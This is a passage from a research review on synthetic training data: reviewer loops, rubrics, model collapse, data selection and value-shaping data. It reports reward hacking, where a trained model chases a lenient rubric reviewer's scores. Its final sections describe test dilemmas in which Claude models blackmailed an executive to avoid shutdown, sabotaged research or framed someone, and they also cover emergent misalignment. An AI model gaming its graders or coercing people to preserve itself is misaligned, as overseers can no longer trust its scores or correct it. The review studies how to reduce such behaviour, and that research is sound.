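Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with rubric scores as rewards. At regular intervals, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the reviewer had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o mini as the reviewer, the share of these medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger reviewer, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

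Both reviewers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of these mistakes, the reviewer passed an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. For example, it might pass an answer on "contains an irrelevant number and gives the correct total" just because the answer contained an irrelevant number. In another 35%, the reviewer gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the exact point. Rubricon's rule of one requirement per criterion should help with the first kind.

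A better reviewer can't make up for gaps in the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that even after a model was trained with a strong reviewer, judges with the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that required an answer to include something. The trained model's answers were longer and made more claims, but they were less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics caused this, but their evidence is a correlation.

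In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguished score-chasing from ordinary leniency by comparing two reviewers' scores. They trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the reviewer, and had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same answers to a separate test. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. If GPT-4o mini were merely lenient, its scores would be too high by a similar amount throughout and would still rise and fall with Claude's.

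Their remedy is to leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, so that no single criterion is rewarded at every step. On science questions, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, although the score still fell from its peak. A revision loop could comment on a random subset of criteria in each round and apply the full rubric at the end, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

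### When approved data trains the next generator

A generator can get steadily worse if a developer repeatedly trains it on its own output and uses each new version to write the next dataset. This is called model collapse. Rare material tends to disappear first. If one in 100 of a generator's word problems is about rainfall, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a generator trained on that sample may never write one. Mistakes also accumulate, because each version learns the previous one's errors and adds its own.

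Reviewing can prevent this if the reviewer is good enough. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a condition for a single generation. Their theorem covers a simple model that learns to sort examples into two classes from unlimited machine-labelled data. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, and let t and f be the reviewer's true-pass and false-pass rates, as before. The trained model becomes perfectly accurate if

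p < t ÷ (t + f)

If p is above this limit, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. p is below the limit when pf < (1 − p)t, that is, when the reviewer accepts more correct labels than wrong ones. For the lenient pass mark from earlier, with t at 0.9 and f at 0.3, the limit is 0.75, so training would succeed even if almost three-quarters of the original labels were wrong.

The bar is this low because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a reviewer with the same error rates for both classes. If a reviewer consistently passes a particular misconception, the model could still learn it.

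Feng and colleagues also tried selection on news summaries. They trained Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a dataset, had it summarise all the articles, and trained new models on selected summaries. Training on the eighth that overlapped most with human-written summaries produced a better model than training on the full set of human summaries. Selection by Llama 2 itself also helped, but selection by a version of Llama 3 that wrote better summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Both Llama models selected the summaries that were most predictable to them and didn't use a rubric, so other kinds of reviewer might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a reviewer only because it writes well.

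Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, examine what happens over many generations. Their theory uses linear regression, a method of estimating how strongly each input affects a numerical result. The reviewer has its own estimate, which may be wrong, and accepts data points that are close enough to what it predicts. In one generation, reviewing helps if it removes more random error than it adds bias. In the long run, the model converges to the reviewer's estimate, whether or not that is correct. Leaving out random noise, the distance between the model's estimate and the reviewer's shrinks like this:

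distance after k generations ≤ ρᵏ × starting distance

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. A stricter reviewer makes the model converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up. For the noise to vanish as well, the number of accepted examples has to keep growing.

In this invented example, the true value is 10, the generator starts at 7, and each generation halves the distance to the reviewer's value.

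| Generation | Reviewer's value is 10 | Reviewer's value is 11 | Reviewer's value is 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.25 | 10 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Eventually | 10 | 11 | 14 |

With the unbiased reviewer, the generator reaches the truth. With the slightly biased one, it improves for two generations and then gets a little worse, but still ends up better than it started. The strongly biased reviewer eventually leaves it further from the truth than when it started. But after one generation, the strongly biased reviewer has produced the most accurate generator of the three, so a short trial could lead a developer to choose the worst reviewer.

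Yi and colleagues saw much of this pattern in a model that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a reviewer, the digits got much worse. With a reviewer trained on 60,000 real images, they improved quickly, then levelled off at slightly lower quality than digits from a model trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker reviewers, they levelled off earlier or got worse. The reviewer's verdicts seem to have passed on information from real images that the digit model was not trained on.

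A small language model trained on its own news summaries also improved and then levelled off over 15 generations. But its reviewer ranked the summaries by comparing them with human ones, an advantage that a reviewer with only a rubric doesn't have.

The amount of data matters too, as the theory predicts. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), a model trained on the same amount of filtered data in each generation first improved and then got worse. Increasing the amount each time usually avoided the decline. But preventing collapse doesn't remove bias. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model's political bias grew over generations even though the researchers controlled for collapse.

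### Lost variety

A dataset can become less varied even if every item in it is good. Yi and colleagues' reviewer kept the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because the digits that were easiest to draw would otherwise have dominated the dataset. It still rejected too many of the less common ways of writing each digit.

Using several generators can help. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had models write new answers to the questions in Dolly, a human-written dataset. In one version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote all the answers, and in another, four models of similar size from different developers shared the work. The researchers then trained Llama on each version and measured the perplexity of its new answers, meaning how unpredictable they were to the original Llama. Completely predictable text would have a perplexity of 1.

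| Training data | Average perplexity of new answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1.30 |
| Answers from Llama alone | 1.26 |
| Answers from four models | 1.38 |
| Answers from people | 2.68 |

Training on Llama's own answers made its writing more predictable, while training on a mixture of four sources made it less predictable than the original model's. But the mixture closed only about 6% of the gap in predictability between the original model and the one trained on human answers, and some of that change may mean only that the text sounded less like Llama. The better evidence is that, in another test, the model trained on four sources predicted human-written text more accurately than the one trained on Llama's answers.

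This experiment had no reviewer. In a loop, a single reviewer that strongly favors one style could remove much of the variety that several generators provide.

### Checks a developer can run

A developer can look for score-chasing by running a trial in which every item goes through the same number of rounds, even if it passes early. Otherwise, only the hardest items reach the later rounds, and the averages for different rounds aren't comparable. A second reviewer from another model family scores every version, but its scores and comments never reach the generator or affect which items the system keeps. People rate a smaller sample. The results might look like this invented example.

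| Round | Loop's reviewer | Held-out reviewer | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

The loop's reviewer is more lenient than the other reviewers from the start, which a higher pass mark could correct. But its scores also keep rising after round one while the other reviewers' scores level off and then fall, and that is the warning sign. Capping revision at one round would be best here.

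The human ratings matter because the two reviewers may miss the same flaws. As in the essay experiment, no rater should see two versions of the same item, and the developer should also hide the round number from them. If the change in an item's rating between two rounds has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 50 items are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.4 points.

To measure how much the reviewer's comments add, the developer can run a second trial in which the generator is told to revise but gets no comments. If the human ratings improve just as much in that trial, the developer can change the reviewer or stop running reviews between rounds.

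To check diversity, a developer can compare equal numbers of first drafts and accepted items. One common measure, Self-BLEU, calculates how much of each item's wording also appears in the others. Another represents each item's meaning as a list of numbers and calculates how far apart the items are. The two measures can give different impressions, so it is worth using both. In Schaffelder and Gatt's study, human answers scored 89 and the models' answers 80 on a diversity scale from 0 to 100 based on Self-BLEU. On the measure of meaning, which runs from 0 to 1, they scored 0.97 and 0.95.

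If the accepted items are less varied, the developer can find the cause by measuring the variety of the same items before and after revision. If revision makes them more alike, the reviewer's comments probably need to change. If they become more alike only after filtering, a quota for each category may be enough.

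## Do higher review scores make better training data?

A reviewer scores one example at a time, but an example's value in training also depends on the model and on the rest of the dataset. A new version of Mia's shopping problem could score 10 on every criterion and still not improve the small model, because it already solves such problems or the dataset already contains a thousand of them. Results from the experiments in earlier sections were mixed. The reviewer's contribution in PaDA-Agent was too small to separate from chance, and a single reviewer barely helped in GRA, but Autodata's loop questions trained a better model than its one-pass questions.

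### A refined dataset that experts preferred

In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested a working pipeline at Flitto, a language-data company, that turns recordings of conference talks into question-and-answer pairs. They switched each of its two optional stages on and off, producing four versions of the dataset from the same 40 Korean sessions on medicine and finance. Each version has about 2,600 to 2,800 pairs.

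In the first optional stage, a model corrects probable errors in Flitto's transcript before it goes to the generator. The model finds them by comparing the transcript with two others that commercial speech-recognition systems made from the same recording.

The second stage reviews and revises the finished pairs. GPT-5.2 scores each pair from 0 to 10 on four dimensions, and a pair passes if it gets at least 7 on every one. The system labels a pair as failed if any score is below 4 and as needing human review if its lowest score is between 4 and 7, but both kinds go through the same revision loop. Each pair gets at most three rounds, and revision stops early if its score drops, or rises by less than 0.5. Only pairs that pass enter the dataset. The stage also removes near-duplicates and pairs whose wording is tied to a particular session.

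Four language models and six experts in medicine or finance then rated a sample of 50 pairs from each version, without knowing which version a pair came from. They scored the pairs from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and depth.

To measure how useful each version of the dataset was, Shin and Kim asked six small open models 115 questions about the topics of the sessions. With each question, the model received the three pairs most similar to it from one version. A correct answer earned 1 point and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

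| Optional stages used | Rating by models | Rating by experts | Accuracy with the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.81 | 3.36 | 0.767 |
| Transcript rewrite only | 3.90 | 3.46 | 0.706 |
| Review loop only | 3.84 | 3.46 | 0.785 |
| Both | 3.99 | 3.58 | 0.748 |

Using both stages raised the models' rating by 0.18 and the experts' by 0.22, and all six experts rated the fully refined version above the unrefined one. Accuracy fell slightly, from 0.767 to 0.748. The dataset was very useful, since the same models scored only 0.231 without it, but refining it didn't make it more useful.

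A difference may fail to reach statistical significance just because the study was too small, so Shin and Kim decided in advance how large a gain would matter. The models' rating had risen by 0.18 on a scale with a range of 4, or 4.5%. If that improvement carried over fully, accuracy would rise by 0.045, which they set as the threshold. The 90% confidence interval for the actual change in accuracy ran from −0.040 to +0.001, which rules out a gain that large. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since there is no particular reason to expect ratings and accuracy to change by the same proportion. But the top of the interval is so close to zero that a much smaller threshold would have led to the same conclusion about gains.

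The result is more sensitive to the choice of questions. Shin and Kim started with 163 questions and removed 48 whose reference answers shared more wording with one version, refined or unrefined, than with the other. With all 163, the fully refined version did better than the unrefined one by 0.023. A model had written most of the questions after reading corrected transcripts, so the removed questions may well have favoured the refined version unfairly. Still, which version does better depends on how strict the filter is.

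### The loop and the rewrite had different effects

The overall result combines the effects of the transcript rewrite, which seems to have done harm, and the review stage, which may have helped. The rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.061, or about seven of the 115 questions, while the review stage alone raised it by 0.018, or about two questions. Because one of their nine planned comparisons could easily look significant by chance, Shin and Kim required a p-value below 0.0056. The rewrite's effect met this threshold (p = 0.0015), but the review stage's did not (p = 0.025).

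In the table, adding review also raised accuracy among the versions with a rewritten transcript, from 0.706 to 0.748. This is weaker evidence because it wasn't one of the nine planned comparisons. The study therefore gives little reason to reject capped review loops in general, but more reason to distrust the ratings, which favoured the transcript rewrite as well.

It is unclear why the rewrite did harm. When the transcript changes, the generator writes almost entirely new pairs, and only 1.3% of the questions in the rewritten-transcript version also appeared in the unrefined one. The recordings were also clean, so there were few errors to correct. Rewriting might help with noisier recordings.

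The review stage had a small effect partly because it changed little. About two-thirds of the pairs came through it unchanged. Most of the others must have been rewritten rather than deleted, because the four versions were within about 6% of each other in size. Fewer than one rewrite in a hundred changed a number or a technical term, and the prompt told the model not to add factual claims. One of the loop's four dimensions was whether a pair made sense on its own, so a pair could fail and then pass with the same facts.

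A test of whether the pairs contained new information gave a similar result. Shin and Kim asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the questions without giving them any documents. In the unrefined version, 35.6% of the pairs were sound and contained something that neither model knew. The share was between 36.1% and 36.9% in the other three versions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

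The reviewer also cost less than the transcript rewrite. Writing a pair cost about $0.016, the rewrite added $0.017, and the reviewer added $0.006. For data that a model will look up, Shin and Kim recommend keeping the review stage and testing the rewrite before paying for it.

### Looking up data is different from training on it

The main test gave models the pairs to read while they answered questions. Shin and Kim argue that this is the most favourable test of a dataset's content, because a model that can't benefit from a fact in front of it is unlikely to benefit from training on it. That is reasonable for facts, but much training data is meant to teach a skill or a way of answering. Reading about Mia's notebooks won't help a model answer a question about train tickets, but training on many problems like Mia's might teach it to ignore irrelevant numbers. Better explanations could also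 help in training even if they contain no new facts.

Shin and Kim trained two models on each version of the dataset, but their experiment can't settle whether higher review scores make better training data. Fine-tuning lowered scores on multiple-choice tests by 1.6 percentage points on average, and only 9 of 96 results were better than before fine-tuning. Models trained on the fully refined version scored 0.51 points higher than those trained on the unrefined one, but the difference wasn't significant. When no version of a dataset improves a model, the experiment provides little evidence about which version would be best in a training run that works.

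### Cases where filtering helped

Other studies trained models on filtered data and did find a benefit. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025) made training data for LLaVA, a small model that answers questions about images. GPT-4o examined LLaVA's mistakes and wrote new questions, answers and image descriptions to target the same weaknesses. Another model drew the images for many of the examples. GPT-4o rated each finished example as incorrect (1), partly correct (2) or fully correct (3), and the researchers kept only the 3s.

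The next table shows the effect on OK-VQA, a test with questions that require outside knowledge as well as the image.

| Synthetic data added to LLaVA's usual training set | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0 |
| Only examples with the lowest rating | 57.5 |
| All examples, unfiltered | 58.8 |
| Only examples rated 3 | 61.5 or 63.3 |

The paper gives 63.3 in its discussion of filtering but 61.5 in its main results for what appears to be the same training run. Even with the lower figure, filtering more than doubled the gain from synthetic data, from 1.8 points to 4.5. Filtering helped much less on a test of science questions, where the score was 73.0 with it and 72.2 without it.

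There were many real faults for this filter to catch, because an image generator can draw something that doesn't match the description, which makes the answer wrong. Among examples based on one set of photographs taken by blind people, GPT-4o rejected about 81% of those with generated images but only 34% of those with the original photographs. The result also shows that a model can be useful as a reviewer of its own text, despite the risk of self-preference.

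In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with random selection at many dataset sizes. They had Llama 3 8B write solutions to mathematics and science questions, then trained the older Llama 2 7B on them. One filter ranked the solutions by DeepSeek-V3's scores for five qualities, such as logic and factual accuracy. Another filter, which took less compute, used a small classifier to predict those scores from the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

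Both filters generally beat random selection, although random selection sometimes did as well or better at medium dataset sizes. As the researchers added solutions in order of rank, the trained model improved at first, got worse as weaker solutions came in, then recovered as the dataset grew. Li and colleagues conclude that quality matters most when data is scarce and that quantity can matter more as the dataset grows. Any advantage over random selection must also shrink as the selected share approaches 100%, where both methods choose the same data.

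### Revised answers and filtered answers

In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a rare test of revision that held the amount of data constant. They used GPT-4o mini to write 10,000 instructions and answers, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on different versions of the answers. In one version, GPT-4o mini revised each answer using comments on it, as in an ordinary loop but with no pass mark. In another, it applied whatever was relevant from comments on a similar, carefully chosen example in an existing dataset. The second method needs far fewer reviews, because one set of comments can guide many new answers.

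In two tests, GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained model's answers against those of a version of GPT-4. The figures are the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for answer length.

| Answers in the training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Not revised | 38.99 | 29.8 |
| Revised using comments on each answer | 42.92 | 30.8 |
| Revised using comments on a good example | 43.96 | 35.9 |

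Ordinary revision raised the first score by almost 4 points and the second by 1. Each AlpacaEval score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the evidence for ordinary revision is encouraging but not conclusive. GPT-4o mini is also from the same model family as the judge, so its second pass could move answers closer to what the judge scores highly. The larger gain on Arena-Hard came from changing the source of the comments.

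Mehri and colleagues then tried filtering the best version. GPT-4o mini compared each revised answer with its first draft, and the researchers kept the roughly 5,000 pairs in which it preferred the revision. Training on 4,000 of these gave an AlpacaEval score of 42.64, higher than training on random subsets. But training on the full 10,000 gave 43.96, so the pairs that failed the check weren't harmful overall. The filter saved training time but didn't produce a better model, so a developer who had already generated all 10,000 pairs would have had little reason to drop any.

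### Why random selection can do as well

Selection has a weaker record with very large datasets. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection methods on two collections, one with more than a million examples and one with over 440,000 conversations. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on each method's selection of 10,000 examples and, for comparison, on five random selections of the same size.

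None of the six methods was significantly better than random selection. For example, when Qwen2 trained on data from the larger collection, the random selections averaged 57.0 to 59.3 on a range of standard tests, and the six methods averaged 54.0 to 59.6. Xia and colleagues pooled scores from very different tests in their significance test, so it could have missed a gain of a point or two. But four of the six methods did no better than the middle of the random range, and three of those scored below the lowest random selection.

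These methods relied on signals such as how hard an answer was for a model to predict, a much cruder measure of quality than a reviewer's rubric scores. Xia and colleagues excluded scoring by a more capable outside model because it would cost too much at that scale. They acknowledge that filters using outside models, such as AlpaGasus, have beaten training on a complete dataset, but those tests used smaller datasets. So the study is a reason to compare any filter with random selection before paying for it, but it doesn't show that rubric scores are useless.

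Random selection may be hard to beat because a random sample keeps roughly the same mixture of topics as the full collection, while selecting by score can favour one kind of example. One method chose mostly very short instructions, and another tended to select long answers. When Xia and colleagues sorted the larger collection into groups of similar examples and took the highest-scoring ones from each group, most results improved. For the method that tended to select long answers, Llama 3's average rose from 47.6 to 52.5. Setting a separate quota for each category in a review loop applies the same remedy.

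*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar result for examples of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers scored 62,562 examples on how well the reasoning was structured, then trained one model on the top 15,607 and another on a random 15,607. The average structure score was 0.84 in the first set and 0.59 in the second, but the models trained on them scored 69.5 and 69.0. The researchers had predicted a gap of more than 2 points. Training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5, so the structure of the reasoning, as scored, hardly affected learning.

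Some selection methods do work at scale. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random selection beat all but two of the methods it tested, but that one method, RDS+, consistently beat a balanced random selection. RDS+ selects examples that resemble samples of the tasks the model needs to learn. Training on 326,000 examples selected this way, about 6% of the collection, gave a score of 50.8, compared with 50.9 for training on everything. Relevance to the task may therefore be a better basis for selection than general quality, although RDS+ was worth the extra computation only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more.

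How much a filter helps also depends on how many of the examples are bad. The lenient reviewer from earlier cut the share of bad items from 40% to 18%. If only 5% had been bad, it would have cut that share by about 3 percentage points and still thrown away a tenth of the good items. GPT-4o's filter for image questions was probably closer to the first case, while many of the large collections used in selection experiments have already had some filtering.

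### Selecting better examples or writing harder ones

Filtering can only select from what the generator has already written. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared a filtered selection from an older dataset, Magpie-Pro, with newly written questions. Magpie-Pro has 300,000 examples, many of them simple requests such as writing a poem about the ocean. For PiKa, GPT-4o took the role of a different specialist for each question and wrote 30,000 harder ones, such as how sanctions and oil prices affected inflation, food prices and banks in Russia in 2015. GPT-4o also wrote several answers to each question, and a reward model chose the best.

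Yin and colleagues used the same reward model to select the top 30,000 of Magpie-Pro's 300,000 examples. Llama 3 8B scored 20.86 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on that selection, 24.06 when trained on all of Magpie-Pro and 32.82 when trained on PiKa. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the selected questions at 3.01 out of 10 on average and PiKa's at 7.39, so choosing the best answers had left the questions easy.

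Difficulty was only part of the explanation. In smaller tests with 10,000 examples, Yin and colleagues changed either the questions or the model that wrote the data.

| Training data | Average difficulty | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PiKa questions and GPT-4o answers | 7.39 | 31.01 |
| Simplified questions and GPT-4o answers | 2.91 | 21.86 |
| Hard questions with Llama 3 70B as the generator | 7.39 | 14.59 |

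Simplifying the questions lowered the trained model's score by about 9 points. Using the weaker generator lowered it by more than 16, even though the questions were equally hard. GPT-4o rated the quality of the examples at 9.57 out of 10 when it generated them and 7.01 when Llama did. So at equal difficulty, a much higher quality score went with much better training results. A loop that rejects drafts for being too easy needs a generator that can answer harder questions well.

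These gains may be narrower than they look. The judge on AlpacaEval was an OpenAI model, and PiKa's answers came from one too, so preference leakage could have inflated the scores. PiKa kept its lead over Magpie-Pro with two other judges, but both were also from OpenAI. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, most of which have definite answers, the model trained on PiKa averaged 63.5 and the one trained on all of Magpie-Pro averaged 63.2. Yin and colleagues included these tests to check that training hadn't damaged other abilities, and the results give little sign that the harder data improved those abilities.

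### Tuning a rubric by its effect on training

If a rubric's scores don't reliably predict how data will affect training, a developer can adjust the rubric using a measurement that predicts this better. In *Optimsyn*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write rubrics, and rewarded it according to the estimated effect of the resulting data on the model they wanted to teach. These rubrics guide the generator as it writes, and no reviewer uses them to score the finished examples.

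The estimate relies on the fact that each training example would push the model's weights in a particular direction. Some directions would improve its answers to a set of validation questions, and others would make them worse. An example's influence is high if its push is close to the direction that helps:

influence = sum over training passes of (learning rate × cos θ)

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and θ is the angle between the example's push and the helpful direction. At 0°, the cosine is 1 and the example helps as much as possible for an update of that size. At 90°, the cosine is 0 and the example should make no difference. At 180°, the cosine is −1 and the example should do harm. A clear, correct shopping problem with no irrelevant numbers could therefore have an influence near zero for a model whose only weakness is adding in every number, relevant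 or not.

For each source document, such as a chapter of a history book, the rubric writer proposes five rubrics. Qwen3 235B then writes a question and answer to fit each one. The rubric writer's reward is the pair's influence if the pair passes basic format and safety checks, and −0.1 if it fails. Fan and colleagues found that the rubrics became more specific to their documents, with fewer general instructions and more criteria such as logical soundness and information density.

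In a test on many subsets of the synthetic data, those with higher estimated influence also tended to produce more accurate models when used for actual training. Differences in influence accounted for 57% of the variation in accuracy across subsets of 2,000 examples and 54% across subsets of 4,000, so the estimate is useful but far from exact.

The finished data did well against published datasets, but not on every test. After training on it, Qwen3 8B scored 56.96% on a set of history questions, compared with 52.76% for the best of the other datasets. On health questions from the same test, it scored 56.97%, compared with 60.51% after training on a rival medical dataset. The datasets came from different generators and source documents, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning the rubrics. Fan and colleagues also calculated influence for the medical data using the official test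 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, so their MedQA score isn't an independent test.

Influence has to be calculated for a particular model and set of validation questions, so a rubric tuned this way could favour data that helps with those questions and little else. A developer with an ordinary rubric can test whether higher scores mean better training data without using reinforcement learning. They can build several training sets of equal size, with the same mix of topics but different average review scores, then train a small model on each and test the models on questions not used in the loop. If the sets with higher scores don't produce better models, raising the pass mark is unlikely to help.

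## Can review and rewriting shape a model's values?

Most of the data in the earlier experiments taught a skill or a set of facts. Developers also use synthetic data to influence how a model acts when it has a chance to do harm. They can't write an example for every such situation, so they need data that improves the model's behaviour in situations they didn't think of.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models and warns that Claude may not always live up to them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used the constitution to review and rewrite training data. They also removed individual steps and retrained the model, which makes their study the clearest test of what reviewing contributes to data about values.

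### Fictional dilemmas as a test

The researchers wanted to fix a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose to do serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude is an agent with access to a company's emails. It learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Two other sets of dilemmas give Claude a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option, averaged over the three sets. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 22%.

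Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned from the internet and books, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

### Filtering for good behaviour

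The first remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. Claude wrote the scenarios and responded to them, and a judge kept only the transcripts in which Claude resisted the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. Filtering with a preference model, which predicts the answers people prefer, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging what good behaviour looked like in these situations.

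The researchers then changed how Claude wrote the responses by adding instructions to its system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. In the best version, they told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. Training on this data, after the same check for harmful behaviour, lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%.

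Two of the published transcripts illustrate the difference. In one, written without the extra instructions, an AI that inspects boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It mostly discusses the rival's safety record, then declines with a brief mention of integrity. In the other, written with the instructions, an AI has a chance to alter the performance data that will decide its future. It explains that this would falsify records, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. A filter that checks only whether the AI behaved well would pass both transcripts.

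### The six steps behind the "difficult advice" data

Training a model on near-copies of a test can fix its result on that test without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic included dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from the training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such dilemmas.

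The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Claude made each example in six steps:

1. It divided the constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. It invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. It drafted the prompt for each scenario.
4. It reviewed the prompt and improved it.
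5. It wrote a first response, with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. It reviewed the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the response to match that section as closely as possible.

In step 4, the reviewer used written guidance on what made earlier prompts unrealistic. For instance, users introduced themselves by name, or wrote long, tidy messages with far more background than a real person would give. In step 6, a new instance of Claude rewrote each response once. The constitution served as the standard, as a rubric does in other systems, but there was no score or pass mark.

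In one finished example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Attacks now move faster than staff can respond, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a threshold. It suggests finding out why the earlier response failed, allowing automatic action where the effects are small and reversible, and speeding up human approval.

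### What the rewrite contributed

The table compares versions of Sonnet 4 trained on the different datasets.

| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, with better-reasoned responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
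| Difficult advice, all six steps | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite (step 4) | | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the response rewrite (step 6) | | 19% |

Leaving out the prompt rewrite made no clear difference, since 2% was within the margin of error. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared without the response rewrite. The model trained on unrewritten responses was only three points better than the one with no extra training, even though Claude had written those responses under a system prompt based on the constitution.

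Oddly, a system prompt was enough for the dilemmas but not for the advice. The dilemmas closely resembled the test, and there was about ten times as much dilemma data, so weaker responses may have been good enough. The quality of each response may matter more when the training data is small and unlike the test.

The difference between the advice data and the test is also the best evidence that training changed something broader than one habit. The model learned from conversations in which it had no decision of its own to make, then behaved better when acting alone with tools. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour, it also did better than the models trained on dilemmas.

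### Why improving answers may teach more than choosing among them

Suppose Claude behaves well in 780 of 1,000 responses and gives a good reason in 78 of those. A filter that checks only behaviour keeps all 780, though nine in ten lack a good reason. The model then trains mostly on the kind of response it already gives. Rewriting can add a good reason to every response. Similarly, a filter that accepts any solution with the answer £14 would keep many that never explain why Mia's age doesn't belong in her shopping bill.

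Including reasons could help because a model could draw many different lessons from an action shown without them. If Claude declines to blackmail Kyle without explaining why, the model might learn to avoid blackmail, or only to avoid it in stories about being shut down. An explanation of why it is wrong to coerce people also applies to planting false evidence. Kutasov and colleagues favour this interpretation, and conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour works better than demonstrations alone.

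However, the two datasets had different kinds of prompt and differed tenfold in size, so the gap between 15% for filtering and 1% for rewriting doesn't measure the advantage of rewriting. The filter also checked only what the AI did, and one that scored the quality of the AI's reasoning might have done much better. The preference model was meant as a broader filter, but it judged these cases poorly.

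The comparison between 1% and 19% is fairer because it changes one step within the same pipeline, but it doesn't show why that step worked. The rewrite gave Claude a second attempt, a fresh start and an instruction to follow one section of the constitution as closely as possible. As in *Constitutional AI*, the second attempt may matter more than the review that precedes it. To compare rewriting with filtering directly, the researchers could have generated two responses to each advice prompt, kept the one that better matched the constitution, and trained another model on the responses they kept.

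### Deleting and rewriting the same examples

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) made a more controlled comparison for a different problem, emergent misalignment. A model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Epifano trained Qwen2.5 14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary chats. Other versions of the data either left out a random quarter or half of the bad examples or replaced their answers with corrections written by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The amount of training was the same for every version.

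The last column shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to 56 questions from an earlier study of the problem, averaged over three training runs. The middle column is calculated from the number of examples in each version.

| Change to the bad examples | Bad examples as a share of the data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter replaced with good answers to new medical questions | 37.5% | 23.1% |
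| A quarter rewritten | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half rewritten | 25% | 14.1% |

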